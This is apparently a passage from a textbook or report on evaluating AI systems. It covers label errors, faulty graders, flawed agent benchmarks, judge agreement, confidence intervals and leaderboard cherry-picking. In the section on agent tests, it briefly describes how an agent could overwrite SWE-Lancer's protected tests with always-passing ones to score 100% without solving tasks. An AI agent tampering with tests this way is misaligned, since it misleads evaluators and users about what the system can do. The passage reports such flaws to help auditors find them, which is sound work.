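A fair comparison can still mislead if the test marks answers wrongly. The reference answer to an item may be wrong, the question may have more than one right answer, or the scoring program may pass bad work or reject good work. Separating the training and test data properly does not prevent these errors. Even if all of the skin-cancer classifier's test photographs come from new patients, a pathologist may have misread some of the biopsies used to label them.

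### Wrong labels

A label is the answer that the scorer treats as correct for an item. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. The largest held 50 million drawings, too many to check by hand, so the researchers used a trained model to pick out items whose label looked less likely than another. Five paid workers then checked each suspect item or, in the two largest collections, a sample of the suspect items. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

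About half of the suspect labels were wrong. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for the drawings. In ImageNet, 2,916 of 50,000 labels (about 6%) were wrong. The true rates are probably higher, because nobody checked the items that the model did not flag.

Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models. But on the mislabelled images, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often, apparently because they had learned the labellers' habitual mistakes. On a test set with more wrong labels, a buyer could choose the worse model because it reproduces those mistakes.

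Vendrow and colleagues (*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, 2025) re-checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks that developers regarded as solved. They gave each question to several language models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. One arithmetic problem mentions 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the reference answer is 2. Another is inconsistent, with ten cattle stalls at the beginning and twenty at the end. On most of the benchmarks, such faults explained more than half of the models' apparent failures.

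The faults had also hidden real failures, because developers assumed that the last few errors were all noise. On most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model scored 100%. Most of the models failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink", answering that "it" was the pen.

### Why label errors matter more near 100%

The effect of wrong labels depends on how good the system is. In the table below, 5% of the reference answers are wrong, and a system never gives the same wrong answer as the reference.

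| True accuracy | Measured score | Answers marked wrong | Share of those that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 43.0% | 7% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 5.9% | 83% |

Mistakes in the test account for five out of six of the strongest system's recorded errors, but almost none of the weakest system's. Even a perfect system would fail a contract requirement of 96% on this benchmark.

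*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished physics research problems. A world expert working without AI could solve a typical one in about a day or less. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several of them wrong. The researchers went back to the experts who had supplied those problems, and the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answers to those problems were all right, and its final score was 49 out of 50. If four of the faulty solutions had gone unnoticed, it would have scored 90% instead of 98%.

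Checking only the answers marked wrong can raise a score but never lower it. This is a minor concern here, because the answers were numbers that an agent was unlikely to match by guessing or by mistake. A later check found two problems that did not specify which convention to use, and the researchers accepted every convention the agents had used. Each agent attempted the full set only once under each set of conditions, so the exact score is less certain than the finding about the reference answers. When a system is as good as the people who wrote the reference answers, its disagreement with one of those answers is no longer strong evidence that the system is wrong.

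*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing on a larger scale. Physicists audited questions from six benchmarks, each in their own subfield, and sorted 308 apparent errors by cause. The question or the reference answer was faulty in 194 cases (63%), the grader had rejected a correct answer in 95 (31%), and the model had made a mistake in only 19 (6%). One question asked for an energy without defining the units of its variables, and two common conventions gave answers that differed by a factor of four.

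On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, correcting the test raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol from 47.3% to 78.7%. The increase came from removing questions, not from accepting more answers as correct. The physicists removed 86 of the 202 questions, and the model had failed all 86 on every attempt in an earlier run. It averaged about 95 correct answers on the original 202 questions and about 91 on the remaining 116. Removing unanswerable questions is right, but a developer could use the same procedure to discard hard ones. Whoever decides which questions to drop should therefore not know which ones the system failed.

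The skin-cancer classifier found 36 of 40 melanomas in darker skin, exactly 90%. Suppose the manufacturer asks pathologists to re-examine only the four it missed, and one turns out to be benign. Sensitivity rises to 36 of 39, or 92.3%. If the benign lesion had instead been among the 36 it found, sensitivity would be 35 of 39, or 89.7%, and the classifier would fail. It would also fail if an unflagged lesion labelled benign was actually a melanoma, because it would then have found 36 of 41, or 87.8%. Re-examining only the misses would not reveal either of these labelling errors.

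### Faulty scoring programs

Even when the labels are correct, the program that compares answers can make mistakes. One of the physics questions asks for the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight *P*. The model answered *P*/(3√6) and the reference answer was √6*P*/18. These are equal, but the grader compared how the formulas were written and gave no credit.

Two programs can also give different scores for the same metric. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference, so its scores depend on how the program splits text into words. As mentioned earlier, settings alone could move them by 1.8 points. A larger gap appeared on CritPt, a physics benchmark. An outside firm had reported 32.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol on 70 challenges, but Ansari and colleagues obtained 82.6% on 56 of them before rewording any questions. The selection of challenges cannot explain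 most of the gap, because even if every correct answer in the first test had fallen within those 56, the score would have been only about 40%. The rest must come from how the two groups ran and marked the test. A contract should therefore name the scoring software and its version as well as the metric.

The hidden tests in programming benchmarks can be too strict. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that one of its models often failed, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one task, the hidden tests called a function by the name "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair with a differently named function failed. Because OpenAI选 selected tasks its model often failed, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty tasks still make up 16% of the benchmark's 500, even though three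 experts had checked every task before its release.

Tests that are too lenient do more harm in a conformity assessment than overly strict ones, because they produce false passes. They are also harder to find, since people have little reason to complain about an undeserved pass. When OpenAI audited the successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, human engineers identified tests that accept incomplete work as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while AI agents did so in only 4.1%.

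### Tests of AI agents

Tests of AI agents can go wrong in more ways, because the agent has to act in a simulated environment, such as an airline's booking system. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions for a sound test. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the scorer reports success if, and only if, the agent has completed the task. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity.

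The clearest example comes from τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the scorer checks that the booking database has not changed. An agent that does nothing also passes this check, so it scores 38%, which is higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o, then a leading model.

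Other faults gave agents a way to cheat. SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the files without the password. It could replace each test with one that always passes and score 100% without solving any tasks. In KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, the scorer varied the input numbers but not their arrangement. This overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

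Some faults lower scores instead. In OSWorld, agents use real websites, and changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks. As a result, the best open-source agent scored 28 points too low on those tasks. Tests that depend on real websites can break without anyone editing them, so certificates issued at different times may be based on different tests.

Zhu and colleagues chose famous benchmarks, not a random sample. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent inspect a much larger set of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged a major fault, one that makes a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks. The share was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and highest in safety and alignment (42.2%), followed by medicine (41.5%).

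Those figures depend on how reliable the auditing agent is. When people reviewed 56 of its major findings, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. Working from the tasks and records of earlier runs, the agent also missed 7 of 21 faults that the maintainers of one benchmark had corrected independently. The overall rate is therefore a rough estimate. The figure for safety tests is less certain still, because the reviewed findings came from 12 prominent benchmarks.

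*Veritas* (2026) provides firmer evidence because the researchers counted a fault only after running a submission that exposed it. On DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, they removed one block of changes from each correct solution, and the incomplete version still received full marks on 36 of 106 tasks. They also confirmed faults in 27 of 82 tasks in another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. One of those tasks asks which genes are more or less active under some condition, and its scorer ignores wrong entries, so an agent loses no marks for listing extra genes.

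### When a language model is the judge

A program can't reliably mark a long written reply by comparing it word for word with a reference, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. The judge's marks should agree with those of competent people before anyone relies on them. Percentage agreement is misleading for the same reason that accuracy is. Suppose an expert and a judge each classify 100 chatbot replies.

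| | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: harmful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Expert: harmless | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 replies. But two raters who each called a random 10% of replies harmful would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%, by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

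κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that labeled every reply harmless would also agree with the expert on 90 replies, but its kappa would be 0.

Neither figure reveals that the judge's errors cancel out in its total. The table shows that it missed half of the harmful replies but raised as many false alarms, so it reported the same 10% rate of harmful replies as the expert. If the developer trained the chatbot to satisfy this judge, the harmful replies it misses could become more common while the reported rate fell. An assessor should ask for the whole table so that these errors are visible.

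According to Caban, kappa fits only when the same two raters mark every item by category. Other statistics suit changing panels of judges or graded scales, such as Krippendorff's alpha, which also equals 1 for perfect agreement. Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 when the score is used to decide on deployment or compliance. These minimums are not an established standard, but an agreement of 0.44 would be far below both. Of 55 papers on evaluating agents, 26 reported no agreement statistic corrected for chance. Caban selected the papers to illustrate various failings, so the share may differ in the wider field.

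High agreement is not sufficient either. Two judges with the same blind spot will agree on the replies they both misread, so at least one judge should be a human expert.

Recent audits suggest that automated scoring is a particular weakness of safety tests. In the safety and alignment benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, 51% of the faults concerned scoring, including unreliable model judges and incomplete marking criteria, whereas in mathematics most faults were in the questions. Model judges are also inconsistent. *Veritas* reports that the single model judge that marks all the work on MCP-Atlas changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks, and rejected a rephrased correct answer in 47. In WebArena, a test of agents on websites, Zhu and colleagues found a judge that accepted an empty reply to questions that have no answer.

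Averaging over many items partly cancels out the judge's inconsistent verdicts, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as accepting any reply that opens with an apology. Running the judge again would only repeat the bias.

### Altering the items to see whether the score moves

A perturbation audit changes test items in a controlled way to check that the score changes only when it should. The score should stay the same if an auditor rewords a question, but change if the auditor reverses the fact that determines the answer. For the skin-cancer classifier, an auditor could rotate a photograph and check that the result stays the same, then cover the lesion and check that the result changes. If the classifier still reports a melanoma with the lesion covered, it is relying on something else in the picture. The method needs no new labels, so it is an inexpensive way to collect evidence of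 construct validity.

These audits can also go wrong. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, tested two small language models on five safety benchmarks and recorded every error in their own work. One alteration relabelled the answer options, but the scoring program built its questions separately and never received the change. As a result, the "altered" items for two benchmarks were all identical to the originals, which would have made a model look perfectly stable under rewording.

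In another case, the test was CrowS-Pairs, which pairs a stereotypical sentence with a less stereotypical one. The software treated the stereotypical sentence as the correct answer, so a model that preferred the stereotype nearly every time scored 0.99, which looked like excellent fairness.

The researchers introduced one error while fixing another. To judge whether a statement was toxic, their new scorer looked for the words that stood for "toxic" and "not toxic" among the model's 50 most probable next words. Usually neither was there, so the scorer defaulted to the more common answer, whatever the model did. Their summary measure divides the change in score when the meaning changes by the change in score when only the wording changes. The denominator is set to at least 0.01. With the broken scorer, the change was 0.2 for meaning, which came entirely from the labels, and zero for wording.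 The ratio was 0.2/0.01, or 20, which looks like strong evidence that the test is valid. The researchers noticed the error only when they inspected the probabilities behind individual scores.

The result of a correct calculation can still be ambiguous. One of the models gave the same answers on BBQ, the bias benchmark described earlier, when the researchers swapped the social groups in the questions, as a fair model should. But it may only have been answering at random, because it got 34% right on questions with three options.

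Li and colleagues also found that mistakenly treating the original and altered versions of an item as unrelated when calculating uncertainty can distort such an audit. They studied ten combinations of model and benchmark and do not say how common these errors are elsewhere, but they show that each error can produce plausible figures. They therefore ask auditors to publish a log of every fault they found, with the figures before and after the repair.

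### An inspection routine

An assessor can catch many of these faults without building a new benchmark. The quickest check is to run systems whose correct score is known in advance. A system that submits the reference solution should score 100%. Systems that return nothing, always give the same answer, or submit the reference solution with an essential part missing should fail. If a system that returns nothing scores 38%, the report should give that figure next to the score of the system being assessed.

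Next, the assessor reads the raw output as well as the mark for a random sample of passes and failures. Even if 50 sampled passes all prove sound, up to about 6% of all passes could still be undeserved.

Experts should then relabel a sample of items without seeing the original label or the system's answer. For the skin-cancer classifier, they should relabel a sample of the lesions labelled benign and all 40 melanomas in darker skin, where one label can decide the result. The manufacturer should decide beforehand how to handle lesions the pathologists disagree on, and report the score with and without them.

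Finally, a second programmer writes another scoring program from the written definition of the metric, and both programs score the same saved outputs. Any item they score differently should be checked. For example, one program might count a melanoma photograph that the classifier could not process as a miss, while the other leaves it out. If three of the four misses in darker skin were such photographs, sensitivity would be 90.0% under the first program and 97.3% under the second. A patient with an unreadable photograph still has a melanoma, so the test plan has to state which rule applies.

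## How many tests are enough

The skin-cancer classifier would score somewhat differently on another set of patients, even if every label were right and the scoring program had no faults. Sampling error is the gap between a test result and the true rate caused by which cases the test happened to include. If a classifier's true sensitivity, the share of melanomas it finds in the long run, is *p*, its score on *n* randomly chosen melanomas will typically be off by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), the standard error. For a true sensitivity of 94%, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points with 400 melanomas and 3.8 points with 40. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many melanomas.

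### From a score to an interval

The textbook 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few items or the score is near 100%. If the classifier had found all 40 melanomas in darker skin, the formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 40 cases are too few to show that it never misses one.

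Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often the textbook interval fails. They simulated 80,000 small benchmarks, with between 3 and 100 items each, for which they knew the true accuracy. Even at 100 items, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, which is

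(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p̂* is the observed share, *n* the number of items, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval contains every true rate that would put the observed score within 1.96 standard errors. For 36 melanomas out of 40, it is centred on 86.5% and extends 9.5 points either way.

| Melanomas | Found | Sensitivity | 95% Wilson interval | Is 90% demonstrated? |
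|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, as first reported | 376 of 400 | 94.0% | 91.2% to 95.9% | Yes |
| Lighter skin, as first reported | 340 of 360 | 94.4% | 91.6% to 96.4% | Yes |
| All, new patients only | 257 of 280 | 91.8% | 88.0% to 94.5% | No |
| Lighter skin, new patients only | 221 of 240 | 92.1% | 88.0% to 94.9% | No |
| Darker skin | 36 of 40 | 90.0% | 77.0% to 96.0% | No |

Before the auditor removed the patients who also appeared in the training data, the whole interval for all melanomas lay above the 90% threshold. After the correction, the score is still above 90% but the interval extends below it, so the test no longer shows that the classifier meets the threshold. The test never showed this for patients with darker skin, and the classifier could be missing anywhere from 4% to almost a quarter of their melanomas.

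The 95% means that if many assessors each drew a random sample and calculated an interval in this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for sampling error. Wrong labels, leakage or photographs from an unusual clinic can shift the whole interval, and a larger test with the same fault gives a narrower interval around the wrong figure.

### Who has to prove it

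A classifier that has not been shown to fail a requirement has not necessarily been shown to meet it. With 36 out of 40, a critic cannot show that the classifier falls short in darker skin, because the interval reaches up to 96%, and the manufacturer cannot show that it meets the requirement, because the interval reaches down to 77%. The outcome therefore depends on which of them has the burden of proof.

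If a critic must prove that a classifier fails the requirement, small tests favour the manufacturer. In a test with 40 melanomas, a classifier that found only 33 (82.5%) would not be shown to fail. In a test with ten, the same would be true of a classifier that found eight. The manufacturer could then pass most easily by testing as little as possible. If the manufacturer must instead prove that the classifier meets the requirement, a small test makes this harder, which gives the manufacturer a reason to collect more data.

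In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study of driverless cars for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock put the burden of proof on the developer. They assume that the cars are no safer than human drivers unless the data show otherwise, because wrongly concluding that the cars are safer is the dangerous mistake. The same reasoning fits a cancer test, though patients go without a good one while its manufacturer collects evidence.

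A Bayesian analysis gives a more graded answer by using the test results to update a prior, the set of probabilities that describes what the assessor believed before the test. If the assessor considered every sensitivity from 0 to 100% equally likely beforehand, the probability that the classifier truly finds at least 90% of melanomas is about 82% overall and 39% in darker skin. The second figure is below one half, even though the score was exactly 90%, because there are more possible rates below 90% than above. An assessor may reasonably find 82% encouraging, but it does not meet a rule that requires 95%.

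### Planning the size of the test

The lower end of the Wilson interval clears a threshold *t* when the number of items exceeds

*n* = *z*² *t*(1 − *t*) / (*p̂* − *t*)².

For a threshold of 90% and a score of 94%, this gives about 220 melanomas. At the corrected score of 91.8%, it gives almost 1,100. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the margin between the score and the threshold, so a classifier that barely exceeds the threshold needs a very large test to show it.

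If a manufacturer collects exactly 220 melanomas and the classifier's true sensitivity is 94%, the measured sensitivity will fall below 94% about half the time, and the test will then be inconclusive. The right-hand column below allows for this risk.

| True sensitivity | Melanomas needed if the score equals the true rate | Melanomas needed for an 80% chance of demonstrating 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | about 860 | about 1,670 |
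| 94% | about 220 | about 390 |
| 96% | about 100 | about 160 |

These numbers apply to each group separately. With only 40 melanomas in darker skin, a classifier would have to detect all of them to demonstrate 90% sensitivity, and one with a true sensitivity of 94% has about an 8% chance of doing so. The original test was therefore very unlikely to show that even a good device met the requirement for these patients, and the testers could have calculated this before collecting any photographs.

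An assessor who only cares about shortfalls can calculate just the lower limit, using *z* = 1.645 instead of 1.96. This reduces the number of melanomas needed from 220 to about 150, and is legitimate if the test plan specifies it in advance. A result of 257 out of 280 would still fall short.

### Failures too rare to see

A requirement may concern a failure so harmful that it should almost never happen, such as at most once in 10,000 uses. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of *f* with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough tests to bring that chance down to 5%:

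*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*) ≈ 3 / *f*.

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is almost exactly −*f*. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. If a system passes all 500 items of a safety benchmark, the result rules out only failure rates above 0.6%. At a rate of 0.6%, a system used a million times a day would fail 6,000 times a day.

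One failure during the test raises the requirement from 30,000 to about 47,000 tests, and two raise it to about 63,000. A system's failure rate also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. A system that fails once in 20,000 uses, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure.

Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets this standard fails about once in ten billion hours. Observing one failure would take, on average, more than a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

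Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two possible solutions. The first was to find and repair faults, then extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program had failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the required level, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. The second was to run several separately written programs and let them vote. Voting multiplies the reliability only if the programs fail independently, and showing that they do at such low failure rates would also require too many tests.

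Their calculation is less discouraging for software that receives few inputs and can process them quickly. A program that handles one input a day in service but takes a tenth of a second to run would need about 16 months of testing. Many AI systems are closer to this case than to flight control, since a classifier can process 30,000 photographs in an afternoon. Testing is then limited mainly by the supply of independent cases with reliable answers.

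Driverless cars have no such shortcut. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the formula above, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take the same cars about 400 years and 8.8 billion miles, because they would have to be involved in about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before releasing the cars.

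### Earlier evidence and staged release

Strigini (2021), a specialist in software reliability, remarks that this conclusion was "not news", and that assessors have to take into account what they know before the first test drive. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), which Strigini co-wrote, shows how to do so without introducing optimistic assumptions. In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, the assessor must choose a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When failures are very rare, the conclusion depends heavily on those probabilities, many of which nobody can justify. Zhao and colleagues require only a more limited statement, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its engineering goal. They then use the prior that gives the most pessimistic result while remaining consistent with that statement.

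Suppose the goal is a death rate one hundredth that of human drivers. If the test drives produce no deaths, the most pessimistic prior gives a 90% chance that the car only just meets the goal and a 10% chance that it is very slightly worse than human drivers, or odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers requires odds of 19 to 1, which takes about 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor starts with only 50% confidence that the car meets the goal, the number rises to about 273 million, almost the same as without any earlier evidence.

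The method therefore avoids most of the driving only if the 90% is well founded. For conventional safety equipment, such as a simple system that stops the car, developers could base it on design checks and the record of similar equipment. For a large neural network, they have much less to base it on. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too demanding to verify.

Another reply is that a regulator need not be confident about a product's whole lifetime on the first day. An aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more, but it makes only about a thousand test flights before certification. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that certification initially requires confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. If they fly safely, that record supports confidence in the next six months, when the fleet is larger.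 *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) develops this approach for driverless cars, whose operators already expand in a similar way.

Staged release limits the harm from a bad system, but the people around the first vehicles bear the risk while the evidence is weakest. A software update or a new city also changes what evaluators can infer from the earlier miles. Staged release works only if failures are discovered. A fatal crash is noticed at once, but a melanoma that the classifier misses may not be diagnosed until a year later, at another clinic, after hundreds more clinics have bought the device.

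Waymo's latest safety claim is based on more than 270 million miles driven by the end of June 2026, close to the 275 million in the RAND calculation. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. The fleet drove these miles in service and with many versions of the software, so they are not a test of one unchanged system. The 275 million figure also assumes no deaths. The requirement rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they can support a conclusion after fewer miles, but a low rate of serious injuries is only indirect evidence about deaths.

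### Related items count for less

All the calculations so far assume independent items. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, recommends clustering, which means calculating the standard error from groups of related items. When Miller applied it to real results on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it almost doubled.

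If every group has *m* items and results within a group have a correlation of *r*, *n* items are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Suppose the classifier's 280 melanoma photographs were two each from 140 patients, with a correlation of 0.5. They would be equivalent to about 187 independent photographs, and the interval would widen from 88.0–94.5% to 87.0–94.9%. Splitting the data by patient prevents leakage, but the assessor also has to account for the grouping by patient when calculating the interval.

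Miller's formula uses the central limit theorem, and Bowyer and colleagues found that it too gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups. In their simulations of grouped items, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups reached the intended 95% coverage at every size. Bowyer and colleagues accept the simpler formulas for benchmarks with thousands of independent items, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Whether a benchmark qualifies depends on whether its items are independent as well as on how many it has. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) therefore plans the precision of a test by its number of sources as well as its number of items.

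An evaluator can compare two systems more precisely by testing both on the same items. Suppose the classifier finds 257 of the 280 melanomas and a rival finds 246. If the evaluator treats the results as separate samples, the difference is 3.9 points, with an interval from about −1 to 9, so it could be chance. But if both systems ran on the same photographs, the evaluator can look at the cases where they disagree. If the classifier alone found 15 melanomas and the rival alone found four, the interval for the difference narrows to about 1 to 7 points. Miller recommends such paired comparisons wherever two systems answered the same questions. The manufacturer could then show that its classifier finds more melanomas than the rival, but still not that it finds 90% of them.

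### Repeated runs

A language model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Running it several times reduces this source of chance, but adds no new questions. With *K* runs on each of *n* questions, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

(variance between questions + average variance within a question / *K*) / *n*.

Running each question more times shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two runs per question then cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Running 40 questions 100 times each therefore gives a much less precise estimate than running 4,000 different questions once. Repetition adds nothing for a classifier that always gives the same answer to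 the same photograph.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the American standards agency NIST, addresses the underlying confusion by separating accuracy on a benchmark's own items from accuracy on the population they represent. This is similar to the earlier distinction between empirical and expected error. The guidance recommends that evaluators choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. The classifier's 91.8% accuracy is exact for the 280 photographs in its test, so only the claim about future patients needs an interval.

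Testing for consistency requires repeated runs. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers ran every task six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would get a whole family right, with four attempts at each of its four tasks.

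The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When all 16 attempts had to succeed, they averaged 86%. The stricter measure also separated models that had looked similar. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all 16 attempts had to succeed.

Part of the drop is arithmetic. If a model gets a task right in five runs out of six, its single-try score on that task is 83%, but the chance that four runs drawn from those six are all correct is only 33%. If Astra's errors had been independent, its single-try score of 97.8% would have produced 16 successes in a row only 70% of the time. The actual figure was 92.4%, because runs on the same task mostly had the same result. Failing one task, however, only weakly predicted failing close variants of it. An evaluator with a limited budget will therefore learn more from varying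 the questions than from repeating them.

Neither figure estimates how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one model had failed during development. People solved 90.8% of the original tasks on a single try, but nobody measured their consistency. The choice of confidence interval also matters on this benchmark, because most models solved at least one attempt in every family, a score of 100%. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results, would have given that score an interval of zero width, so Kelly and colleagues used the Wilson interval, which runs from 97.3% to 100%.

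A requirement should specify which kind of success is needed. For the skin-cancer classifier, consistency would mean giving the same correct answer when a nurse photographs a melanoma twice, in slightly different light. A sensitivity of 91.8%, measured on single photographs, does not show how often the second photograph would change the answer.

### Picking the best of many tries

Reusing a small test set is risky because reporting the best score from many versions overstates performance, and the overstatement grows with the noise in the scores. If the scores of ten equally good versions vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will on average be about 3 points above their true level. With 27 versions, it will be about 4 points above.

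In 2025, Chatbot Arena was the most influential ranking of language models. Visitors to the site compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let some companies test many private versions and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4.

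To show the effect of chance, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any company could test several versions, and that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. It also rejected the claim that private testing could add 100 points, which came from a simulation whose result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. LMArena promised to label a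 score provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

LMArena is right about the simulation. The paper is inconsistent, putting the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. The margins of error on the identical copies, roughly 21 points either way, suggest that the best of 27 equal models would gain about 20 points by luck. That is far less than 100, but enough to move a model several places. The overlapping margins support the critics as much as the operators, because a company that is allowed to choose between two results within the margin of error will choose the higher one.

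Fresh votes remove the luck from a score, though only gradually if the old votes still count, but a company keeps the advantage of having chosen among versions that really differ. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. But a company that submits one version then competes with the best of 27. Willison, a programmer and blogger, objected that the operators' first reply skipped this point, and that hiding the other scores deprives the public of useful information.

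A fresh test is also the cleanest remedy in a conformity assessment. If there is no new data, the assessor can ask how many versions the manufacturer tried and demand stronger evidence. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of versions tried. In a single test with 400 melanomas, a classifier has to find 372 to demonstrate a sensitivity of at least 90%. If it was the best of ten versions, it has to find 377, so the 376 in the manufacturer's original report would not have been enough.

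## Testing whether groups are treated equally

On new patients, the skin-cancer classifier found 92.1% of melanomas in lighter skin and 90.0% in darker skin. The 95% confidence interval for this 2.1-point gap runs from about 5 points in favour of patients with darker skin to 15 points in favour of those with lighter skin, so the test doesn't establish whether the classifier treats the groups equally. Comparing two groups takes more data than measuring one, because both rates are uncertain.

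The fullest public record of such comparisons comes from hiring. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to it. The law covers software that scores or sorts candidates for a job or promotion, but only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or letting it overrule other evidence.

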